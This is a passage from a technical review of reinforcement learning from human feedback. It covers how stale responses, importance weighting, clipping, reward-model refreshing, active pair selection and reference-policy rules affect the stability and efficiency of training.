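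The researchers found s = 100 too unstable for instruction following. With 1,000 prompts, training goes through the whole set every 32 updates, so it would have used each prompt about three times between refreshes. The two tasks also had different learning rates and other settings, which may explain the instability better than the task does. Where the researchers updated the reference policy along with the generating model, changing s also changed how often the reference was updated, which matters because responses in the maths runs could collapse in length without those updates, as a later section describes.

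If the generating model can lag by ten or more updates without harm, it doesn't have to wait for each update to finish.

### Generating and training at the same time

In synchronous training, the machines generate a batch of responses, then train on it before generating the next. Machines that finish generating early sit idle until the longest response in the batch is done. Generation and training also run best on different software. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that vLLM, a popular generation library, generated text 12 times as fast as a popular training library when both ran a 7-billion-parameter model.

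Asynchronous training gives each job its own machines:

1. The generating machines hold version 7 of the model and write a batch with it.
2. Meanwhile, the training machines take the previous batch, which version 6 wrote, and use it to turn version 7 into version 8.
3. The training machines send version 8 to the generating machines and start on the batch from version 7.

Every response is now one update stale, even though the generating model gets new weights after every update. The lag increases if generation takes longer or finished responses have to queue.

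Before building such a system, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how much staleness RLHF can tolerate. They used the Reddit summaries and, like Tang and colleagues, a large "gold" reward model in place of people. A 410-million-parameter policy generated N batches at once, with N ranging from 1 to 64, and then trained on them one by one, so N corresponds to s.

PPO did best at N = 1 and almost as well at N = 2, then got steadily worse as N increased further. Staleness slowed the policy's progress, so it had improved less by the end of the 256 updates, but the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence from the starting model stayed the same. RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO without a value model, also performed much worse with stale data, even in a version that the researchers had modified to handle it.

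Online DPO tolerated staleness much better than the other methods and was the only one to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. It trains on two responses per prompt. To check whether the second response explained its advantage, the team trained a policy to imitate the better of two responses, but staleness hurt this method too. They suggest that the contrast between the better and worse responses makes DPO robust.

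Larger policies were more robust to staleness. The policy with 2.8 billion parameters finished close to the best result even at N = 64. Enlarging the reward model did not improve robustness in the same way.

The asynchronous system used online DPO with a lag of one update. On summaries, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy matched synchronous training and finished 25% faster. A chatbot based on Llama 3.1 8B beat human-written answers 57.2% of the time under either schedule, and asynchronous training took 38% less time. On GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.6% after 129 minutes of asynchronous training, compared with 52.2% after 218 minutes of synchronous training. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this 68% faster, which is the increase in speed. Training time fell by 41%, about the same saving as for the chatbot.

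Using idle generating capacity to write four responses per prompt instead of two made training faster still. Training on the best and worst of the four took half as many updates and ran 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, but at the same win rate the policy had drifted further from the starting model.

### Importance weights

Methods such as PPO and GRPO need a correction when an older policy μ wrote the responses used to train the current policy π. The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by an importance weight:

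w(x,y) = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

Suppose the old policy writes a certain response 2% of the time and the current one writes it 1% of the time. The response is twice as common in the batch as it should be, and a weight of 0.5 corrects this. In general, for any quantity f,

E[f(y)] with y from π = E[w(x,y) · f(y)] with y from μ

provided that μ can produce everything that π can. The correction is exact on average, but individual batches can be far off.

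Long responses are a problem because their weights can become very large or very small. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the weight is also a product, with one ratio π/μ per token. Suppose a few updates make every token in a response 1% more likely. The weight is then about 2.7 after 100 tokens and about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. If every token becomes 1% less likely instead, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004.

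Real changes go in both directions and partly cancel, but long responses still cause trouble. To see how much, we need a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. The effective sample size of a batch is

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw²

Four responses with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. With weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 20, their effective sample size falls to 1.1, because one response determines almost the whole update.

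Suppose that each token's probability moves up or down by about 2%, independently of the others. The logarithm of the weight then has a standard deviation of about 0.02 × √T for a response of T tokens. At 1,000 tokens this is 0.63, and a batch of 512 responses is equivalent to about 340 fresh ones. At 10,000 tokens it is 2, and the same batch is equivalent to about nine. Reasoning models often write responses of 10,000 tokens, so a lag that is harmless for a batch of short summaries may ruin a batch of long proofs.

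Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report this kind of failure in *Stable Asynchrony*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, using responses up to 10 updates old, and capped the weight of each response at 8. This cap had delayed collapse longer than any other cap or filter they tried, but the effective sample size still shrank until a few responses dominated each update. The gap between the generating and training policies then widened suddenly, and reward and accuracy fell sharply.

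The remedy lowers the learning rate when a batch becomes unreliable, in proportion to the square root of the batch's effective sample size. If the effective size falls to a quarter of what is usual for fresh responses, the learning rate halves. The remedy also uses the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted update. With both changes, training remained stable at a lag of 128 updates. On a long task with tool use, training with a lag of only two updates matched the best synchronous accuracy in 42 hours instead of 105.

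### Clipping and where it fails

Capping a weight limits how much one response can influence an update, but it introduces some bias because the weighted average no longer equals the average under the current policy. PPO and GRPO instead clip each token's ratio, usually to the range 0.8 to 1.2.

This per-token limit doesn't prevent large changes in the probability of the whole response. In the earlier example, every token became only 1% more likely, well within the limit, but the 1,000-token response became 21,000 times as likely. *RAPID* (2025) describes an algorithm that multiplies the token ratios first and then clips the result, which it calls crucial to keep the ratios from growing too large over a whole response.

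*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) raised the interval to s = 1,024 to find out what fails. With the usual clipping band, GRPO clipped more and more tokens and its accuracy levelled off early. With a much looser band, from 0 to 5, the model learned quickly at first and then collapsed. The stale responses still held useful information, but the loose band also let through something harmful.

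The harm was traced to responses that scored below their group's average. Training repeatedly lowers the probability of the tokens in such a response, until one token is less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the old policy wrote it. The current policy would almost never write that token, so it would almost never reach the text that follows. GRPO still adjusts the later tokens, because it checks only each token's own ratio of new to old probability, not the product of the ratios before it. Removing the text after these unlikely tokens from training prevented the collapse, but removing the tokens themselves did not.

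Tian and colleagues therefore kept the loose band and discarded any below-average response that contained such a token. This method needed only four refreshes for 4,096 updates, compared with 1,024 refreshes for standard GRPO with s = 4. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models and trained 1.53 times as fast on average. This is good evidence that the failures of training on stale data come partly from the correction method, not just from the age of the data.

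A single band also works poorly when a batch mixes fresh and old responses. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that staleness varies widely within an asynchronous batch, with a long tail of very old tokens. A narrow band restricts learning from most tokens, while a wide one constrains the oldest too little. The paper proposes narrowing the band as a token's staleness increases.

### Swapping weights in the middle of a response

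A long response may take several minutes to write, and many updates can finish in that time. In the asynchronous system that Noukhovitch and colleagues built, the generating machines complete their responses before they load new weights. In *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025), the generating machines instead pause briefly after every update, load the new weights, and continue the same half-written responses.

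If a response takes ten minutes to write and the trainer completes an update every 30 seconds, about 20 successive versions of the model write parts of it. When the response is complete, its first tokens are about 20 updates old and its last tokens are nearly fresh, so each token has its own staleness. The system can still calculate importance weights if it records each token's probability when the token is written.

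The generating machines save time by storing intermediate calculations for the tokens they have already written. This creates another mismatch after a swap, because the new weights continue from calculations made with the old ones. Recomputing them would remove the mismatch but slow generation down. Piché and colleagues compared the two options and found that keeping the old calculations moved the output only slightly further from the current policy's.

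The PipelineRL experiments used 128 GPUs to train a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with importance weights capped at 5. PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast as a conventional system that made 32 updates per batch, the most it could make without diverging; it diverged at 64. Some tokens in PipelineRL were nearly 50 updates old, older than any in the conventional runs, but its effective sample size was similar to that of a conventional run with only eight updates per batch. The age of the oldest token is therefore a poor guide to how far the whole batch has drifted. The speed comparison is less certain, because the researchers simulated the conventional system by adapting PipelineRL and estimated its speed on the full set of machines.

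The technique spread quickly. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, call PipelineRL the de facto implementation in open-source reinforcement learning. They describe training as a queue in which the trainer sits idle if generation is too slow, and finished responses wait and grow stale if it is too fast. Two of their large coding runs capped staleness at 16 updates. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes a similar safeguard that discards a response if too many versions of the model contributed to it.

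### How much staleness is too much?

Studies give very different limits on how stale responses can be. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) reports that accuracy fell for GRPO and two of its variants as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16. *DORA* (2026), which describes a large asynchronous system, reports almost no loss of quality from responses one version old. Stale responses were correct 55.6% of the time and fresh ones 58.9%, but hard problems need longer responses, which take longer to generate and are more likely to be stale. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap was below 0.6 percentage points. This comparison measures only correctness, and a stale response may be less useful for training even if it is correct.

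Part of the disagreement may come from counting updates but ignoring their size. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both s and the learning rate, η, which controls how far each update moves the weights. They trained two small Llama models on maths problems with plain GRPO. The table gives the number of updates before training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

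| Interval | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| s = 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| s = 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on the product of the refresh interval s and the learning rate η. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. This makes sense because the product roughly measures how far the policy can move from the generating model between refreshes. Doubling s therefore requires halving η to keep the product the same.

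Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate, and halving it doubled the number of updates before failure. A developer who lowers the learning rate and sees the reward climb for longer may only have postponed the collapse. But some settings were stable. With s = 32 and learning rates of 8 × 10⁻⁸ or below, the larger model trained for about 1,400 updates without trouble, more than twice as long as it would have lasted if it had followed the pattern of the failed runs.

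The exact threshold doesn't carry over to other systems. The conventional runs by Piché and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and made up to 32 updates per batch without diverging. The product of those two numbers is ten times the level at which the Llama runs collapsed. Piché and colleagues used a larger model, very large batches and capped importance weights, any of which could have helped. Song, Xu and colleagues also ran most settings only once and could tell when a run collapsed only to the nearest refresh. Their advice to tune s and the learning rate together seems sound, but each developer has to find the limit for their own system.

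Where the staleness arises also matters. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, split it into two parts:

staleness = updates made while the response is being written + updates made while it waits in the queue

Keeping more responses in the queue brings no benefit if the trainer already has enough to process, so the researchers discarded the surplus whenever the queue grew too long. They first discarded responses that had waited longest or whose early tokens had changed most in probability under newer weights. Discarding by age alone would have removed too many long responses, which tend to come from hard problems.

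The filter recovered the accuracy lost in ordinary asynchronous training and kept nearly all of the speed. On six maths benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model averaged 41.1% with synchronous training, 36.3% with ordinary asynchronous training and 41.3% with the filter. On problems that required running code, the scores were 45.1%, 29.2% and 47.9% respectively. In a separate timing test, an update took 97 seconds synchronously, 26 seconds asynchronously and 28 seconds with the filter.

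Nearly all of the 2026 evidence comes from tasks such as mathematics, where a program checks the answer almost immediately. For preference training, the best evidence still comes from Noukhovitch et al. and Lanchantin et al. Both studies used models of up to 8 billion parameters and a frozen reward model that scores responses within moments. In both, DPO still performed well when the generating model was several updates behind the model being trained.

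People take longer to judge a response than a program does. If a labeller needs ten minutes and the trainer updates the model every 30 seconds, the model will have been updated 20 times since it wrote the response when the label arrives. Ziegler and colleagues paused training whenever the labels fell behind. A system that learns from live users, such as the one behind the code editor Cursor, has to allow for the time it takes to collect their reactions.

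## Updating the reward model while the policy trains

Fresh responses are of limited use if the reward model that scores them is out of date. In the preference-training experiments on synchronisation, the reward model stayed frozen while the policy's responses drifted away from the reward model's training data. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calls such a reward model "stale", a term engineers also use for old responses.

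### Why a frozen reward model goes out of date

Suppose the starting model writes summaries of 20 to 40 words, and raters usually prefer the longer ones because they leave out less. A reward model trained on these choices learns to give longer summaries higher scores, and the policy then learns to write summaries of 80 words. Raters would now prefer something shorter, but the reward model's score keeps rising with length. Another 100,000 labels on short summaries would do little to correct this.

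*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this can happen even with unlimited data. Training on the starting model's responses finds the weights that best predict people's choices between those responses. A different set of weights usually predicts choices between the current policy's responses better, and training on more of the old data won't find it. The argument assumes that no set of weights reproduces people's preferences exactly, which seems a safe assumption for any real reward model. If one did, it would be the best on every kind of text, and training on enough of the old data would eventually find it.

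The policy can move very far from the starting model during training. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a run by Anthropic in which the average ratio of the trained policy's probability to the starting model's exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion. Raters who saw only the starting model's output would almost certainly never have seen responses like the trained policy's.

### Three ways to refresh it

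The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's responses. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a trade-off in how long to train between collections. Training too briefly wastes information in the labels, while training too long leads the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores unreliably. The developer also has to decide what to do with the old reward model and the old labels.

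One option is to retrain the reward model from scratch on all the labels collected so far. Ziegler and colleagues did this at each of their 19 refits, putting a new, random final layer on the original language model and making one pass through the labels. They spaced the refits evenly by number of labels and collected labels faster at the start, so about half of the refits fell in the first 29% of training. They also rescaled each reward model's outputs to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. Without this, a refit could change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward, even if the new reward model ranked every response as the old one did.

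Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared ways of combining labels over four rounds. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human labellers and labelled responses to 1,000 prompts per round. The policy had 410 million parameters. After one round, the average score the 7-billion-parameter model gave the policy's responses fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, the average stayed positive whichever labels the researchers used. Training on all the labels worked best. Using only the newest labels, or a fixed-size sample from every round, did somewhat worse.

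Keeping all the labels takes more compute each round because the dataset keeps growing. The newest labels also make up a shrinking share of the data, although they are the only ones about text that the policy currently writes. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all past reward models instead of keeping all the labels. This worked no better than using the newest reward model alone when the reward models were small, but almost as well as keeping all the labels when they were larger.

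A developer can instead continue training the last reward model on the new labels. This takes much less compute, but the model may forget what it learned from the old labels. Mixing in some old data, as the iterative version of GRPO does, limits this forgetting. In the extreme case, the developer updates the reward model slightly on every new batch of labels and uses each label only once.

| Remedy | Cost | What it forgets |
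|---|---|---|
| Refit from scratch on all labels | Grows with the square of the number of rounds | Nothing, but new labels are a shrinking share |
| Refit from scratch on the newest labels | One round's labels each time | All earlier labels |
| Continue from the last version | New labels, plus any old ones mixed in | Older judgements, unless old labels are mixed in |
| One small step per batch | One reading of each label | Older judgements, gradually |

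Wolf and colleagues restarted the reward model from the same base in every round, so their results show the value of old labels but not how much a continuously trained reward model forgets.

### Refreshing without new labels

Because human labels are costly, several groups have tried to update the reward model without buying more. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels but give more weight to pairs that the current policy π is likelier to write than the starting model π₁ was:

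w = [π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x)] / [π₁(y_w|x) · π₁(y_l|x)]

The weight omits the rater's choice because a person's preference between two texts does not depend on which model wrote them. In comparisons of Reddit summaries scored by a larger reward model, a 1-billion-parameter policy won 62.9% after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after training with two such refits.

This result is weaker evidence for reweighting than it appears. The raw weights varied so much that the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.01. In a separate test, moving the reference policy while keeping the original reward model raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two thirds of its gain did not need a new reward model.

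*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (2024) retrains the reward model on the policy's own responses without new human labels. When Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented a version of this method that adds synthetic labels, it did worse than PPO in three of four comparisons. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) reports that continually adapting the reward model to the policy's current responses during PPO speeds up training. These methods can make better use of existing human labels, but they cannot reveal how people would judge a new kind of response.

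Refitting the reward model more often does not always help. Ackermann and colleagues got better results by refitting after every 100,000 training samples than after every 25,000 or 50,000. They suspect the cause is PPO's value model, which has to start learning again whenever the reward model changes. They also considered refitting after every policy update, as in their theory, but judged it computationally infeasible.

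### One cycle of continuous training

Asghari and colleagues update the reward model with one small step per batch instead of refitting it fully. They also use a form of REINFORCE, which has no value model for the changing reward model to disrupt. Their policy is a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model already fine-tuned on example answers. The reward model starts from the same network, and its final layer is called a head.

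Each cycle works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, sampling every token from the five it considers likeliest.
2. For each prompt, the system selects two of the 16 responses, and a simulated rater chooses between them. This yields 64 labels.
3. The reward model takes one training step on those 64 choices, using the Bradley–Terry loss.
4. The policy takes a step on the same prompts. For each prompt it learns from the labelled pair and from the pair with the highest and lowest scores among the 16, according to the updated reward model.
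5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, which the rater never sees. It takes another step, using the best and worst responses to each prompt and the second best and second worst.

The updated policy then begins the next cycle. Each cycle produces 2,048 responses but only 64 labels.

For a prompt X and a pair of responses Y and Y′, the policy's weights θ move in the direction

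Δθ = (p(Y ≻ Y′ | X) − ½ + ε) · ∇ log π(Y|X) − β · Σ ∇ KL(π_avg ‖ π)

Here p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a rater would choose Y, and ε is a small positive constant. The sum runs over the tokens of Y. The KL term pulls the policy towards π_avg, a running average of the policy's recent weights, which the next section discusses.

The system uses every pair in both orders. If the reward model gives Y a 90% chance of winning and ε is zero, Y gets a signal of +0.4 and Y′ gets −0.4. Even for a labelled pair, the signal comes from the reward model's estimate rather than the rater's choice, so one careless label affects the policy only indirectly.

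### Collapse, and the constant that prevents it

Without ε, which Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge", the win rate rises for a number of batches and then falls sharply. They call this "tanking" and report that it also happens with earlier online algorithms. Keeping a checkpoint from before the fall, or lowering the learning rate to delay it, gave worse results than adding ε.

They do not explain why such a small change works, and a standard result about REINFORCE makes it surprising. If Y comes from the policy's full distribution, adding a constant to every signal has no effect on average:

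E[∇ log π(Y|X)] = Σ π(Y|X) · ∇ log π(Y|X) = ∇ Σ π(Y|X) = ∇ 1 = 0

But this policy samples only from the five most likely tokens at each step. If M is their combined probability, the same calculation for a single token gives ∇ log M instead of zero. A positive constant therefore pushes probability towards these tokens and away from the rest of the vocabulary.

This suggests a plausible explanation. Lowering the probability of a losing response can push probability onto text that the policy never samples during training, much as DPO can raise the probability of a response missing from its dataset. The reward model never scores that text, so nothing corrects the shift, but ε may limit it. However, the calculation is not exact for pairs selected by their scores, and Asghari and colleagues did not test for such a shift.

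Having a reward model also mattered. The best version they found without one, which updated the policy directly from the choices, did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online algorithm.

### Choosing which pair to label

The plain online version picks two of the 16 responses at random for labelling. The full method uses the reward model to estimate how informative each of the 120 possible pairs would be, then picks the pair with the highest estimate.

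A single reward model cannot do this well. If it gives two responses equal scores, it may have learned that people are evenly split, or it may simply not know. To distinguish these cases, Asghari and colleagues add 100 alternative heads to the reward model, each of which produces its own score. The system then selects the pair with the greatest disagreement:

(Y, Y′) = arg max Var_Z [ p(Y ≻ Y′ | X, Z) ]

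where Z runs over the 100 heads. Suppose all the heads give Y a 50% chance of winning. The variance is zero, and a label would teach them little, although nobody could predict what the rater will choose. If half the heads say 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

The heads would be useless for this if training made them agree everywhere, so each one adds the outputs of two small networks to the main score. One network has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on the labels. Where there are many labels, the trained network learns to cancel the random one, and the heads converge. Elsewhere the random network's effect remains, and the heads disagree. The heads share the main network and add less than 5% to the number of parameters. They affect only the choice of pair, since the policy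 learns from the main score.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to classify a comment about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The heads disagreed least about the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most about "Neutral." and "positive". A rater's choice between the first two would show at most a preference about wording, while a choice between "Neutral." and "positive" shows which answer is right.

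Dong and colleagues use a simpler rule in their iterative DPO recipe, pairing the best and worst of eight responses according to a fixed reward model. These pairs give the policy a strong contrast to learn from, but when the score gap is large, the reward model can often already predict the winner. Asghari and colleagues train the policy on such extreme pairs and reserve the labels for pairs on which the heads disagree.

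### How much of the gain comes from each change

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels. The win rate is the probability that the simulated rater would prefer the trained model's response to the starting model's, averaged across 1,000 prompts not used in training.

Four methods appear in the comparison, and they differ in more than their schedules.

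| Method | Updates | Pair to label | What the policy trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | After all labels | Two samples from the starting model | A random pair for each prompt |
| Periodic | Every 400 batches | Two samples from the last round's policy | A random pair for each prompt |
| Online | Every batch | Random two of 16 | Labelled pair and high–low pairs, with ε |
| Full method | Every batch | The two of 16 with most disagreement | Labelled pair and high–low pairs, with ε |

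Asghari and colleagues say that the other three methods all do much better than offline training and that the full method does especially well. They give the tenfold figure only for the full method, so it does not measure the gain from continuous updating alone.

The gap between the online curve and the full method's curve measures the effect of choosing informative pairs fairly cleanly. The full method also has a larger main head, but the researchers found that a larger head did not help the other methods. The gap between the periodic and online curves is harder to interpret, because the online method differs in more than how often it updates. It also picks the best and worst of 16 responses, trains on an additional unlabelled batch each cycle, and uses ε. A periodic method with those features might close part of the gap. The methods are also compared by number of labels, not by computation,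 and the online method generates many more responses per label.

The simulated rater, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, is another limitation. Its choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, as the policy's own reward model assumes, whereas real raters differ from one another, get tired, and may be inconsistent. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models, which makes its preferences complex enough. Their point about complexity is reasonable, but the same simulator also judged the final models, so a method that learns its quirks faster gets a higher win rate whether or not people share those quirks. They also withhold many of the settings that another team would need to reproduce the result.

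The abstract goes on to predict a 1,000-fold gain at one million labels. To get this number, the researchers fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

with separate values of a and b for each method. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain in data efficiency grows as n^(c − 1), where c is the full method's b divided by the offline method's. Going from a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels to a 1,000-fold gain at a million requires c to be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the projected gain would be about 230-fold.

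The projection also assumes that the offline curve continues to follow the formula up to a billion labels, 5,000 times the number of prompts in the experiment. The formula itself assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100% with enough labels. If either levels off earlier, as a model of fixed size might, the ratio could be very different. Unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured in a simulation, the 1,000-fold gain is a guess about how the two curves continue.

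### What exploration theory assumes about rounds

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that online DPO, which does not deliberately seek varied responses, can fail to collect informative labels. In their example, there are only two possible responses, and the starting model almost never gives the better one. With constant probability, online DPO remains well short of the best policy for at least ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds of one label each when β = 0.01. Sampling from the current policy doesn't help because it almost never produces the better response, so the labels needed to learn about that response aren't collected.

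The same difficulty limits the disagreement method, which chooses the most informative pair from 16 responses that the policy generates. If the policy produces a good response only once in a million attempts, that response will probably never be among those the heads compare.

Xie and colleagues' algorithm, XPO, changes what the policy tends to write. In each round, it compares one response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, then adds a term to the DPO loss:

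α · Σ log π(ỹ)

where the ỹ are all the responses so far from the reference policy. Minimising the loss now lowers the probability of responses that the reference policy already gives, which leaves more for unfamiliar ones. If an unfamiliar response turns out to be good, the policy improves, and if it is bad, the label rules it out. After T rounds, the best policy found falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to

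e^(2R) · √(C/T)

up to logarithmic and other factors, where R is the largest possible reward and C measures how different the available policies are from one another. Halving the shortfall therefore takes about four times as many labels. Unlike the coverage condition for DPO, C does not require the starting model to give good responses. But the factor e^(2R) is already about 22,000 when R is 5, so the guarantee is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how many labels a real run needs.

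Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, found that methods of this kind can still collect uninformative comparisons. If the reference policy nearly always gives a poor response, XPO's comparisons mostly confirm that the new responses are better than a poor one, and reveal little about which of two good responses is better. VPO, an earlier method, samples both responses from the current policy. It may keep comparing the same two responses even though it remains unclear how either compares with a third.

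Their solution is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, so the standard of comparison improves as training goes on. They measure success by regret, which is the total shortfall from the best policy over all T rounds. Their bound on regret grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

This bound is about √T when β is close to zero and T^(2/3) when β is 1. The average shortfall per round falls more slowly than in earlier bounds, but the bound no longer contains factors that grow exponentially with the size of the reward. The proof covers only a fixed list of responses with no prompts, a much simpler setting than language model training.

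A 2026 method called DEPO keeps a record of which kinds of comparison have already been labelled. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, represent each pair by a vector ψ, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two responses, and give it a bonus proportional to

√(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

where the matrix V accumulates the vectors of all past pairs. After 100 comparisons in the same direction, the bonus in that direction is about a tenth of what it was after one. This plays a similar role to disagreement among the 100 heads, but it depends only on which pairs have been labelled and not on the answers.

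In all these analyses, a round contains a single label, after which the algorithm refits to the entire history and finds the exact optimum. Chen and colleagues also present the online loop this way. Neither periodic nor continuous training works like this. A language model can't be refit and fully optimized after every label, and the bounds don't cover a reward model that takes one small step on each label and is never trained on it again.

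The theory does not imply that frequent updates are necessary. Xie and colleagues note that their guarantee still holds if the algorithm runs fewer rounds with a larger batch in each. Dong and colleagues cite a theorem in which the number of rounds depends on the complexity d of the reward function, while the batch size grows as d/ϵ², where ϵ is the acceptable error. Halving the error then requires four times as many labels per round but no more rounds.

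Results for reinforcement learning in general support the same conclusion. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), under certain conditions an algorithm that collects T samples needs to change its policy only about log(T) times to match fully online learning. For 200,000 samples, log(T) is about 12, although the theory leaves out constants that could make the actual number of changes much larger. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation Under Adaptivity Constraints* (2021) distinguishes algorithms that fix the batch boundaries in advance, as periodic RLHF does, from those that decide during training when to switch policies.

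These theorems rely on deliberate exploration within each batch, but the periodic method in the Asghari experiment labelled random pairs. The only method that chose informative pairs also updated after every batch. Ziegler and colleagues noted in 2019 that large batches suit established techniques for choosing informative examples. Running the periodic method with pairs chosen by disagreement would show how much of the tenfold gain depends on continuous updating.

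## The reference policy when there are no rounds

A developer who trains in rounds can choose the reference policy between rounds. They can compare the original fine-tuned model with the latest one and decide which of them the next policy should stay close to. Continuous training has no pauses, so the developer has to choose a rule for setting the reference in advance and have the training program apply it.

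The simplest rule is to keep the starting model as the reference for the whole run. A reference reset copies the current policy into the reference every few dozen or few hundred updates. With a moving average, the reference shifts a little towards the policy after every update. Asghari and colleagues use a moving average in their continuous system and call it an "anchor".

### What repeated resets add up to

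With a fixed reference, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Suppose the developer trains the policy all the way to that optimum, resets the reference, and starts again. If r_t is the reward model's score during step t, then

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_{t−1}(y|x) · exp(r_t(x,y)/β)

Each step multiplies the result of the one before, so after T steps

π_T(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) · exp( Σ r_t(x,y) / β )

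If the reward model never changes, the sum is T·r, and the exponent becomes r/(β/T). The final policy is then the same as the one from a single run with the starting model as the reference and a penalty of β/T, so ten steps at β = 1 are equivalent to one run at β = 0.1. If the reward model does change, the final policy is the optimum for the score averaged over the T steps, again with a penalty of β/T. Any error in the scores that stays the same from step to step also accumulates.

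For example, suppose the starting model gives a good response 20% of the time, the good response scores one point more than any other, and β = 1.

| Exact steps | Share of good responses | KL from the reference used in that step | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 65% | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 83% | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 93% | 0.04 | 1.27 |
| 5 | 97% | 0.02 | 1.45 |

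Training with a fixed reference stops at 40% however many updates the developer runs, while training with resets reaches 97% after five steps. By then the policy is only 0.02 from its latest reference, so a developer who watched only that number might think the policy had hardly changed.

This procedure is a case of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. Each step of mirror descent maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for moving away from the current point. Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so no approximation is necessary. With KL as the penalty, each exact reset step is a mirror-descent step of size 1/β.

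The theory of mirror descent also gives a rate of convergence. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines C as the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce a best response. After T exact steps, the policy's expected reward is within β·log(C)/T of the maximum. In the example, C is 5, so the bound after five steps is 0.32, and the actual shortfall is about 0.03.

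### How far a moving average lags

A moving average updates the reference's weights by

θ_avg ← η·θ_avg + (1 − η)·θ

where θ is the policy's weights and η, which is not the learning rate here, is the share of the old average that survives. Suppose training moves the policy by the same amount v at every update, and the average then takes in the new weights. If the reference was d behind, the policy's move widens the gap to d + v, and the averaging shrinks it to η(d + v). The gap settles where these balance:

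d = η(d + v), so d = ηv/(1 − η)

With η = 0.9 the reference trails the policy by nine updates' worth of movement, or 9v, and with η = 0.99 by 99v. At that second setting, the gap reaches 63% of its final size after 100 updates. After 10,000 updates the policy is still 99v from its reference but 10,000v from the starting model, and its distance from the starting model keeps growing.

The KL divergence from a moving average therefore reflects how fast the policy has changed recently, rather than how much it has changed in total. To measure the total change, the developer has to keep a copy of the starting model and compare the current policy with it, as a later section on monitoring discusses.

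If the developer resets the reference every R updates, the gap between the policy and the reference grows from zero to about Rv and then drops back to zero. Resetting every 200 updates keeps the reference about as far behind, on average, as a moving average with η = 0.99, but the penalty varies more, from no effect just after a reset to its strongest just before the next one.

The policy won't really move at a steady speed, because the penalty slows it down. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, worked out what happens when it does. For a single direction in weight space, they give

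d_next = (η − αβλ)·d + αg

Here α is the learning rate, g is the reward gradient, and λ measures how strongly a change in that direction alters the model's output. This assumes that g and λ barely change over these updates. The paper's average uses the weights from before each update, so the steady gap is v/(1 − η), or 100 updates' worth instead of 99.

Setting d_next equal to d gives the gap, and the speed follows from it:

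v = αg · (1 − η) / (1 − η + αβλ)

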